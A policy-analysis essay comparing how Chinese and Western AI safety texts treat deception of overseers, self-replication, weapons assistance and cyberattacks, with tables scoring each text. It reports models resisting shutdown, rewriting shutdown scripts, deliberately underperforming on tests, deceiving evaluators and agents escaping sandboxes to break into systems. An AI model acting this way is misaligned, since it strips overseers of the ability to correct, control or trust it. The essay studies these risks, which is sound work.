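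IDAIS lists 32 signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed in both cities. Signatories from companies include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research, who had both signed in Beijing, are not on the list. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but isn't listed, although two of his laboratory's researchers are.

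Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and Hu Naying, who works there, are less famous signatories but matter more for Chinese policy. CAICT helps write China's AI standards and runs its own safety tests, though both signed as individuals, like everyone else.

The Shanghai text discusses deception in more depth than the Beijing text but prohibits less. The Beijing text has a sentence that a government could copy into a treaty. The Shanghai text calls on others to draw red lines and, in IDAIS's summary, leaves open which actions those would cover. It scores 2 on the force scale, against 3 for Beijing, because it requests a future prohibition and doesn't yet prohibit anything in particular. A coder might still prefer a 3 because the statement calls for things AI must "never" do.

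As with self-replication, Beijing's line on deception concerns what a system can do, while the Shanghai request is to limit what it does. A rule about actions is again easier on developers, but for deception it leaves regulators relying on a system to behave well when it could hide bad behaviour.

After the meeting, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The organisers had earlier reported enthusiasm from officials in Beijing, but their account of this presentation doesn't mention any.

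### Deception in Chinese institutional texts

Four months later, CAICT published a long report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, it listed two model-level "frontier risks": "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. The first term seems to mean that a model resists its developers' efforts to make it do what they want. CAICT's example of the second was two AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which is arguably also an oversight problem, since people can't follow the conversation.

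A second report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, followed in January 2026. It describes the behaviour in more detail but doesn't use the label "alignment resistance". CAICT writes that frontier models have refused to shut down, shown an ability to deceive and coerce (欺骗与胁迫) during tests, and tried to evade the tests themselves. It adds that some models behave more safely under evaluation than in real use.

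In this report, CAICT uses 欺骗 ("deceive") only for models that mislead the people testing or running them. For harm to the public, it uses other terms, such as 虚假信息 ("false information"), 深度伪造 ("deepfake") and 欺诈 ("fraud"). English writers tend to use "deceptive" for all of these, so a translator could easily lose the distinction.

CAICT also suggests measures against models that appear to comply while covertly breaking the rules. Testers can make it hard for a model to detect whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. They can disguise a test of dangerous abilities, especially in chemistry and biology, as a routine task. They can also monitor the model's written reasoning along with its answers to check for mismatches. This is a call for measures, so it scores 2.

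All of this draws on Western work. CAICT credits all three methods to Western companies, universities and research groups. Most of its examples of bad behaviour involve American models, although one of the papers it cites comes from Pan Xudong's group at Fudan University. Pan signed the Shanghai statement. CAICT mentions the statement as one of the year's events and says that scientists used it to call for red lines on AI behaviour, but it doesn't endorse the call.

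CAICT discusses the deception of overseers in a few sentences of a report of more than 40 pages. It expects safety work in the short and medium term to focus on the authenticity of online content, and it recommends better watermarks. Its testing has followed similar priorities. The first version of its safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' desire for power, according to ChinAI, but an update a year later reported only on hallucination, meaning models' factual mistakes. In the November 2025 report, CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values.

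In September 2026, a national standards committee addressed deception by AI systems in Framework 3.0, after a think tank had done so. According to MIRI's summary, the framework treats "autonomous disobedience and deception" as risks of models. Disobedience and deception are different failures, and the framework's box of industry examples includes both.

A model that rewrites its shutdown script is disobedient, but it may not be deceiving anyone, because an engineer can see that it is still running and find the altered script. It is deceptive for a model to do badly on purpose when it recognises an evaluation. This leaves much less evidence, since a low score from a model hiding its ability looks like a low score from a weak one. A model could also be both disobedient and deceptive, by reporting that it had shut down while it carried on working.

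Better off switches would help with the first model but not the second, which requires better tests. TC260 seems to recognise this, because it says such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety tests, among other things.

Officials have so far talked more about AI systems disobeying than about them deceiving. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the framework came out, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China called for vigilance over models that get out of test environments, circumvent safety boundaries and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. These could all happen openly, and she did not mention models that deliberately underperform on tests.

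OhmyNews points out that the framework's new case studies also cover social networks for AI agents and attempts to manipulate the answers of AI search tools. "Deception" in a summary of Framework 3.0 can therefore also mean people deceiving a model, as in the search tool case. For deception of overseers, the risk passage and the box score 1. A generous coder might give a 2 because of the general principle on preventing loss of control, but that principle doesn't mention deception.

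### Western texts of 2025 and 2026

METR's example policy, which draws mainly on the EU Code, lists deception among the sources of loss of control. It scores 2 because a company that followed it would have to assess and reduce the risk.

Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in September 2025, a week after TC260 published Framework 2.0. It added the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The update also created a category called "harmful manipulation", for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Google therefore separates harm to users from resistance to developers, much as CAICT does, though resistance to shutdown can be open rather than deceptive, like the disobedience in TC260's example.

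California's SB 53, also from September 2025, has the most specific clause on the Western side. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, including any in which a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Incidents inside a test designed to provoke such behaviour don't count. The clause requires a report but doesn't ban the model, so it scores 2.

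| Date | Text | Whom the deception misleads | What the text does about deception of overseers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | The public | Nothing | 0 |
| Feb 2024 | TC260-003 | "Humans" | Asks companies for caution | 1 |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | Designers and regulators | Forbids the ability, for the other four red lines | 3 |
| Sept 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Users | Nothing | 0 |
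| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | A system's creators | Calls for evaluations, monitoring and red lines | 2 |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Not specified | Has companies assess and mitigate the risk | 2 |
| Sept 2025 | California's SB 53 | The developer | Requires a report to the state | 2 |
| Jan 2026 | CAICT report | Testers and operators | Proposes methods of testing | 2 |
| Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Evaluators | Names it as a risk | 1 |

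Framework 3.0 is close in meaning to the Western texts. TC260 and the Californian legislature both have in mind a model that misleads the people responsible for it, and both treat this as a threat to human control. Framework 1.0, two years earlier, had no such clause.

Both sides relied largely on the same experiments and industry reports, so if researchers found that some of those experiments had exaggerated the danger, the wording on both sides would lose its support. The two sides also agree only on how to describe the risk. TC260 names it, while the EU and California expect companies to address it.

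The overlap on deceptive content is moderate at best. Everyone opposes deepfake fraud, but Chen's main worry is political rumour. A rule that satisfied him would probably cover speech that Western constitutions protect.

No government text in the comparison, Chinese or Western, treats it as impermissible for an AI system to deceive its overseers. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a model deceives its developer, the law requires only a report. A developer that passed on false test results in good faith, because its model had deceived it, would probably have broken no rule.

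China's rules on AI agents may lead to a prohibition on deceiving overseers. The agent policy Chinese regulators issued in May 2026 calls for developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and for users to know about the decisions an agent makes on its own. The policy doesn't forbid agents to hide their actions, though doing so would undermine both aims. Outlook India reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Chinese compliance lawyers already advise companies to forbid agents to delete logs or alter audit records, which an agent could do to conceal its actions. If the standard included that rule, the clause would be the first from either side's authorities to score 3 on deception of overseers.

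## What the texts say about help with weapons and cyberattacks

Loss of control, self-replication and deception are all failures of an AI system, but a model that helps someone make a weapon may be working correctly, because it is doing what its user asked. The texts therefore have to define how much help from a model is unacceptable, and they set different thresholds.

A chatbot could give someone who wants to make a nerve agent access to knowledge by explaining what nerve agents do to the body, as any pharmacology textbook does. It could also give material help by coaching the person for weeks and working out why each batch failed. A chemical weapon still needs somebody in a laboratory, but an AI agent with internet access can carry out a cyberattack itself.

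### The clauses on weapons

The word "weapon" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. The participants wrote that they were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, including risks from intentional misuse. The declaration scores 0 here because a government could have signed it with laboratory accidents in mind. It scored 0 for deception and self-replication on the same grounds, since governments could sign it without thinking of either. A more generous coder could give it some credit here, because it's hard to imagine a catastrophic and intentional misuse of biotechnology that isn't a weapon.

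The IDAIS statement from the scientists' meeting in Beijing four months later is much more direct. In one clause, it rules out AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" and violations of the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This clause concerns material help and scores 3.

"Design" is a narrow verb, since someone who follows a known method to grow a known pathogen hasn't designed anything. The mention of the conventions covers such help for biological and chemical weapons, because the conventions also ban production and stockpiling, but it doesn't cover help with building a nuclear bomb to an existing design. Also, only states can violate a treaty, so a literal reader could conclude that the second half of the clause doesn't apply to terrorists. The scientists surely didn't intend that, and a drafter could fix it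 by referring to the weapons that the conventions ban.

In Framework 1.0, TC260 warns that AI could greatly lower the skill "non-experts" need "to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It adds that AI could design cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in "a wide range of potential targets".

TC260's wording closely follows President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order defined a class of potentially dangerous models partly by whether they could make it substantially easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The next criterion was whether they could enable cyberattacks against "a wide range of potential targets" through automated discovery of vulnerabilities. TC260 uses the same four verbs in the same order, also applies them to non-experts, and then describes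 the same kind of cyberattack. A translator's use of stock phrases might explain one match, but not the whole sequence. The drafters almost certainly worked from the American order or from something based on it.

The order's third test was whether a model could evade human oversight through deception. TC260 seems to have borrowed the American wording on weapons and hacking but not the wording on evading oversight.

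Framework 2.0 has more on weapons and puts more weight on knowledge. Its heading, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" refers to the knowledge, not the model. According to the explanation below the heading, which appears in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), training data may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn how to make the weapons, "undermining existing control regimes".

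The two frameworks also cover different people, because "non-expert" refers to a person's knowledge and "terrorist" to their aims. A trained chemist who joins an extremist group would fall under only the second term.

Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern AI model inevitably gives it knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. As a remedy, TC260 repeats the advice from Framework 1.0 to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, but this does little about a system that looks the information up later. METR also includes filtering in its sample policy for developers.

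The EU Code has the widest clause. As METR reproduces it, the clause covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at every stage from design to use. It also covers significantly increasing the impact these actors could have, so it would apply to a model that helped an expert make a more harmful weapon.

That addition matters because experts also pose risks. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that researchers had used its Claude model for questionable experiments. Some tried to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and others worked on adapting bird flu to mammals. A rule about non-experts would not cover these researchers, whatever their intentions.

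California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of behaviour by the model. These include giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

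The Californian law's definition leaves out information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so it omits most of what the Chinese committee TC260 worries about in Framework 2.0. For example, a chatbot that recited a textbook chapter on nerve agents would concern TC260 but wouldn't meet the Californian definition.

| Text | Danger | Object of concern | Threshold wording | Force |
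|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Weapons | None named | None | 0 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Cyber | Misuse in general | None | 2 |
| IDAIS-Beijing | Weapons | Material help | "substantially increase" | 3 |
| IDAIS-Beijing | Cyber | Attack by the system | "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | 3 |
| Framework 1.0 | Weapons | Material help | "greatly reducing" the skill needed | 2 |
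| Framework 1.0 | Cyber | Material help | "lower the threshold" | 2 |
| Framework 2.0 | Weapons | Access to knowledge, leading to help | None | 2 |
| EU Code | Weapons and cyber | Material help | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | 2 |
| SB 53 | Weapons | Material help | "expert-level assistance", with 50 casualties or $1 billion | 2 |
| SB 53 | Cyber | Attack by the system | No meaningful oversight, with the same harm | 2 |
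| Framework 3.0 | Cyber | Material help and attack by the system | None | 2 |

Framework 3.0 probably keeps a weapons clause, since OhmyNews describes it as including all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans. Its new material covers cyberattacks.

SB 53 includes numbers but still scores 2, because it doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and to report serious incidents.

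### What an evaluator would have to show

The phrases "substantially increase", "greatly reduce" and "significantly lower" all compare what people can do with the model and without it. To show any of these effects directly, an evaluator would need to give two groups the same harmless laboratory task that calls for similar skills, with one group using the model and the other using only the ordinary internet.

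Suppose five of 100 novices succeed without the model and ten of another 100 succeed with it. The model has doubled the success rate, which sounds more substantial than the equivalent increase of five percentage points. None of the texts explains which figure matters. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 points, so a trial of that size couldn't rule out that the model made no difference.

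The comparison also depends on what the group without the model is allowed to use. If its members can use last year's chatbots, each new model may add only a little, and a series of models could each pass the test while their combined help became very large. SB 53 avoids this problem because a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that another AI model gives the same ones.

"Expert-level assistance" is easier to test. The evaluator asks the model and specialists hard practical questions and compares their answers, without needing a control group. But a good answer doesn't show that a novice could act on it. The Straits Times cites a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, which found that turning AI-supplied knowledge into a working biological weapon would still require specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. Models have improved since then,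 but the laboratory work is still necessary. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is even harder to test, because an evaluator can only forecast how many people an attack would hurt.

METR's sample policy has the most practical way to judge whether a model has reached its weapons threshold, which is to compare the model with earlier ones. A model reaches the threshold if its expert-level guidance significantly improves a non-expert's chances of making or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached similar thresholds. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the threshold too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise.

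This approach takes little effort and errs on the side of caution. It also measures everyone else against three American companies' judgements about their own products, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept in a treaty. Since the three models date from 2025, most frontier models of 2026 have probably passed the threshold.

A ban on models with that ability would therefore cover much of the current frontier. METR instead asks for safeguards, including identity checks on users who want advanced chemistry or biology, and filters on questions and answers. It also asks that testers spend thousands of hours looking for a universal way around the safeguards without finding one. Under such a rule, the evaluator tests whether the whole service, meaning the model with its safeguards, gives substantial help. The Beijing line doesn't specify whether "AI system" means the model alone or the whole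 service.

The choice would affect Chinese and American companies differently. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in September 2026 that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't repair every copy. Evaluators therefore have to test open models without their safeguards. METR's policy would not allow open release of models above its threshold, so a strict limit on help with weapons could restrict Chinese companies more.

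According to SESEC, the five risk levels in China's Framework 2.0 depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These criteria don't measure help with weapons. A chatbot with 50 users would rate low on breadth of use, even if it was helping one of them grow anthrax.

### The weapons conventions

The thresholds are vague, but weapons are still a stronger basis for a prohibition than the other three dangers. To ban self-replication, for example, governments would first have to agree that it is wrong in itself. They have already agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons, in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and China and the Western powers belong to both. A clause on AI could refer to the weapons these treaties ban, so neither China nor the United States would have to adopt the other's idea.

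Only states are parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, so neither directly binds a company that releases a chatbot. But both require governments to stop people in their territory from making the banned weapons. The chemical convention also forbids states to help "anyone" do so, while the corresponding clause of the biological convention mentions only states and international organisations. The UN Security Council, including China and the United States, went further in 2004 when it unanimously passed Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to outlaw the making or acquiring of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state actors, and to outlaw helping them do so.

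The treaties provide no test for judging an AI model. A government could carry out all of these duties and still have a company on its territory whose chatbot doubles a novice's chances of success. To apply the conventions to that case, someone would first have to decide how much help from a machine counts as assistance.

The biological convention is also hard to apply to a model's answers, because it bans agents and toxins according to their purpose. A laboratory may legally grow a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, but not in a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification. An inspector can look at the building and count the fermenters, but a model usually has only the question, which a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask. Referring to the convention would establish which weapons the clause covers, but not which questions the model should refuse.

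It would also inherit a weak enforcement system. Unlike the chemical convention, the biological convention has no organisation with inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

Nuclear weapons don't fit the argument well. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises the US Congress, listed five established nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It added India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998. None of them has accepted a universal ban. IDAIS's line on weapons makes no exception for governments, so read literally it would stop American and Chinese weapons laboratories from using AI that substantially helped them design warheads. Neither government would sign that. (Their 2024 statement on nuclear command leaves warhead design alone.)

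A clause limited to non-state actors would avoid the problem. It would match both Resolution 1540 and TC260's concern about extremists and terrorists, and no government would have to give up anything it openly seeks. Some unofficial discussion of misuse by non-state actors has already taken place. In February 2026 CISS, the Tsinghua centre, discussed it in Munich with the Brookings Institution and, separately, with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. The essays CISS published that March include one on terrorists' use of highly capable language models and another on whether China and the United States can curb such misuse.

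METR's policy leaves out nuclear weapons because METR judges that frontier AI couldn't overcome the hardest part of building a bomb, which is getting the nuclear material. It also omits radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", because it expects them to kill relatively few people. TC260's lists don't mention radiological weapons either, though they include missiles, which no general treaty bans. Every list that names weapons includes chemical and biological weapons, both of which are banned by treaty.

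The overlap on these two is strong. Chinese and Western officials are both concerned that a model could make it much easier for a malicious person to produce such a weapon, and both ask developers to prevent this. The overlap on nuclear weapons is moderate, because the texts name the same danger but the governments would want exceptions for themselves. In early 2024, Siddiqui and his colleagues found the two countries closer on CBRN weapons than on autonomy. But part of the agreement is borrowed, as the wording of Framework 1.0 shows, and the government texts still stop at 2.

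### Cyberattacks

The Chinese and American governments both run offensive cyber programmes, and no treaty bans these programmes. The nearest thing to a rule is a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, which a UN expert group with Chinese and American members agreed in 2015.

Each side also worries about the other's models. According to The Standard, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber might seriously endanger China's most important computer systems. He may have had criminals in mind, but his ministry's usual concern is foreign governments.

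In Framework 3.0, TC260 distinguishes three ways AI could disrupt network security. First, AI gives more people the ability to attack, because a person can now launch a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language. Second, defences fall behind, which TC260 links partly to the uneven development of AI between countries. Third, an agent that starts with a legitimate task could form an intention to attack along the way and break into a system by itself. In a box on this third danger, TC260 reports that advanced models in research and testing have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments.

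The Beijing line is closest to the last of these. IDAIS states that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. But "autonomously" can mean that nobody ordered the attack, or only that nobody guided its steps. The Straits Times describes a case of the second kind, recorded by the security company Check Point. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. The attacker gave the models tasks and left them to work out the steps.

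The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, was closer to the danger described in TC260's box. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the company without direction from an outside attacker.

A broad ban on AI systems that can attack would cover both cases, but it would also cover tools that both governments want. The threshold for such a ban could be low. METR's sample policy sets its cyber threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR responds with identity checks and monitoring, because security companies use the same skills to find vulnerabilities before criminals do.

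Refusing all help with hacking also hinders defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. A clause against materially helping an attacker, modelled on the one for weapons, would often block this kind of defensive help too.

Limiting the clause to non-state attackers would work less well for cyberattacks than for weapons. Governments sometimes hire or tolerate private hackers, and establishing who was behind an attack can take months. Each side would suspect the other of disowning its hackers as criminals whenever they were caught.

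This leaves attacks that no person ordered. Neither military gains from an agent that chooses its own targets during a coding task, and developers in both countries have reason to worry. UK government researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed its test sandbox. A ban on unordered attacks would be narrow, but it could be written as a rule about what a system does, without restricting security research or the two governments' own operations. The governments are unlikely to agree on a wider clause while both keep offensive programmes, except perhaps one covering criminal attacks on hospitals or power grids.

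The texts overlap moderately on cyberattacks. Framework 1.0 and the EU Code both say that AI makes attacks easier for less skilled people. On attacks by the system itself, TC260 describes an agent that exceeds its task, while SB 53 also covers an attack that a person starts and then leaves the model to carry out. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the Chinese government would presumably want the same exception for its own agencies.

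## Whether the same words describe the same danger

In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must always be under human control. Three months later, two Chinese ministries proposed limits on exporting the country's most advanced AI technology. A commerce ministry spokesperson said one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would restrict exports of the core technology behind some of the largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that it also deals with tools that detect AI-generated content and with China's minority languages.

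The spokesperson also raised a real safety concern, that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. But an export licence does not stop a model from ignoring its operator. "Human control" in this statement seems to mean mainly the Chinese government's control over who gets the technology. If the phrase can vary that much in meaning, Chinese and Western officials could both use it for years while worrying about different dangers.

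### The case that the agreement is only verbal

Alex Colville of the China Media Project made this argument in 2025 in response to optimists such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The optimists based their view partly on a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it showed "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards.

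Colville reports that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to China's national standard for generative AI, which lists 31 safety risks. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity".

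He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's described the government's efforts to preserve culture but recommended no programmes. Alibaba's chatbot suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

Asking three chatbots a few questions can show little beyond the undisputed fact that Chinese models follow Chinese censorship rules. The question bank is better evidence because it shows that TC260 can turn a concern into a test that companies must pass, with a minimum number of questions and a pass mark. That test covers what chatbots tell the public, and TC260 has written nothing similar for models that resist shutdown.

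TC260's other standards follow the same pattern. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* is a Georgetown University translation of a draft standard on the "safety" of training data, and the translators' note refers to content that shows China "in an unflattering light". TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

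Framework 3.0 puts catastrophic risks in a much longer list. Section 2.1.4, on computing facilities and the environments in which AI runs, begins with technical matters such as backdoors in chips and flaws in software components. In the third item, on foreign policy, TC260 accuses "individual countries" (个别国家) of using export controls and technological monopolies to "maliciously" cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services.

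TC260 classes foreign trade policy as a risk inherent in AI, along with models that deceive their evaluators, although trade policy is a government's decision and not a property of the technology. Framework 1.0 already treated export controls on chips as a supply risk, as DataGuidance noted.

OhmyNews found several other items that American documents on AI risk leave out, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare (attempts to shape what a population believes), damage to cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which algorithms and people's own choices narrow what they see. The framework's third appendix, on trustworthy AI, includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The article concludes that American officials fear technology escaping human control, while Chinese officials fear it escaping the order of state and society,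 and count American export controls among the causes.

That difference has already spoiled one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both topics count as AI safety under TC260's classification.

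Rebecca Arcesati has a milder doubt about Xi's speech. In DigiChina's forum, she notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She accepts that Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" is new and that the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misalignment as AI safety researchers understand it, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

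She also cites an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. In that essay, "human control" seems to have a wider meaning, that people should keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. People could lose that kind of control to a perfectly obedient system by letting it make all their decisions.

Arcesati finds one hint that Xi may be thinking about flaws in the models themselves, his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks". The hint looks weak because TC260 uses the same two terms in Framework 3.0, where inherent risks include false answers, biased data and the loss of chip supplies. The committee lists AI escaping human control as a secondary risk, alongside effects on culture and the environment, but lists models that refuse instructions as an inherent risk. It is therefore hard to tell from Xi's use of the terms which danger he had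 in mind.

### Technical detail, motives and what the scientists say

A government can sincerely fear both political rumours and runaway models, even if they appear in the same long list of worries. TC260's passage on unexpected model behaviour is about shutdown scripts, isolated test environments and evaluation scores. It would make no sense as a rule about political content, because a censor has no reason to care whether a model deliberately did badly on a test.

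The committee's first governing principle also calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), which it lists separately from national security. According to The Straits Times, Framework 2.0 had already described AI making a sudden "leap" in intelligence, then acquiring resources and seeking power. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the framework's principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The commentary isn't policy, but the regulator published it, and it's hard to read as a warning about information.

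Xiaomeng Lu, also in DigiChina's forum, links Beijing's greater attention to safety to the progress of Chinese models. She notes, among other evidence, that Xi also discussed AI safety at length at a national science conference a few days before his Shanghai speech. If she is right, Beijing has a practical reason for concern, since Chinese companies now make models that could misbehave in the ways TC260 describes.

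But Lu also suggests a commercial motive. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for AI red lines in 2025. Chinese leaders have an incentive to show such people and the foreign markets where they have influence that China shares their concerns. Either fear of Chinese models or a wish to sell them abroad could explain the speech.

Rules for companies would be better evidence of which motive matters more. Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Tests of whether a model can be shut down or hides its abilities would support the view that Beijing fears the models themselves, while tests that mostly extend the question bank would strengthen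 Colville's view.

Some Chinese scientists are much more explicit about the danger they mean. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as MIRI quotes him. In a 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. On a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Andrew Yao, who expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people, has called for attention to "existential risks".

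Zeng and Yao are clearly talking about misalignment, and they help lead China's AI safety association, so Chinese officials don't need foreigners to explain the idea to them. Those officials may not act on it, however. Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that many academic discussions of AI governance had limited influence on Chinese policy.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). His group scores loss-of-control safety separately from misuse, and in May 2026 it reported that loss-of-control safety was stagnating while safeguards against misuse improved, according to AI Safety in China. This suggests that specialists in both countries mean much the same thing by "loss of control".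 The argument that the two sides agree only in wording is much more convincing for political leaders and for the rules companies must follow.

### Western meanings have moved too

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped the word "safety" that June and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre CISS, places both documents "firmly within a national security framework".

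A new name can make an institute's work seem to have changed more than it has. Two months after the British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, it published its tests of whether models can copy themselves. A Chinese reader would have been wrong to conclude from the new name that Britain had lost interest in runaway AI.

American policy also has ideological items. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. It also wanted officials to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. A Chinese critic could cite that plan, much as Colville cites the question bank, to argue that Americans use AI policy to police political content and hold back a rival.

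Washington has also restricted access to AI on security grounds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restrictions later ended. The reasoning behind them was similar to what China's commerce ministry gave in October.

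The EU uses a wider definition of risk than the United States. Under the EU's AI Act, a model can pose a "systemic risk" through its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the EU Code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control. European officials might therefore find the social items in Framework 3.0 less strange than American officials would, though they would disagree with TC260 about what counts as harmful content.

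Even Western specialists haven't agreed on what "loss of control" means, so there is no single Western definition to compare with Chinese usage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing definitions from AI research and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then proposes Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control.

### Three checks for a passage

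A reader can ignore the label on a passage and ask three questions about it:

1. Does the passage describe a mechanism, meaning the events that would lead to harm?
2. Does it assign the danger to the model or to a user?
3. Does it propose a test that could show whether a particular model has the problem?

The table applies them to TC260's passage on unexpected behaviour, with its box of examples, and to the EU Code's treatment of loss of control.

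| Check | Framework 3.0 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes. A model disables the script that would shut it down, or does badly on purpose when it recognises a test | Partly. The Code lists sources of risk, such as resistance to changes in the model's goals, but no sequence of events |
| Model or user | Model | Model |
| Test | No | In general terms. Companies must evaluate their models for the risk, but they choose the methods |

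The Chinese passage describes what goes wrong more concretely than the EU text does. An engineer who read it would know to look for changes to a shutdown script. The EU text could apply to more kinds of failure, including ones nobody has seen yet, but it gives the engineer less to look for.

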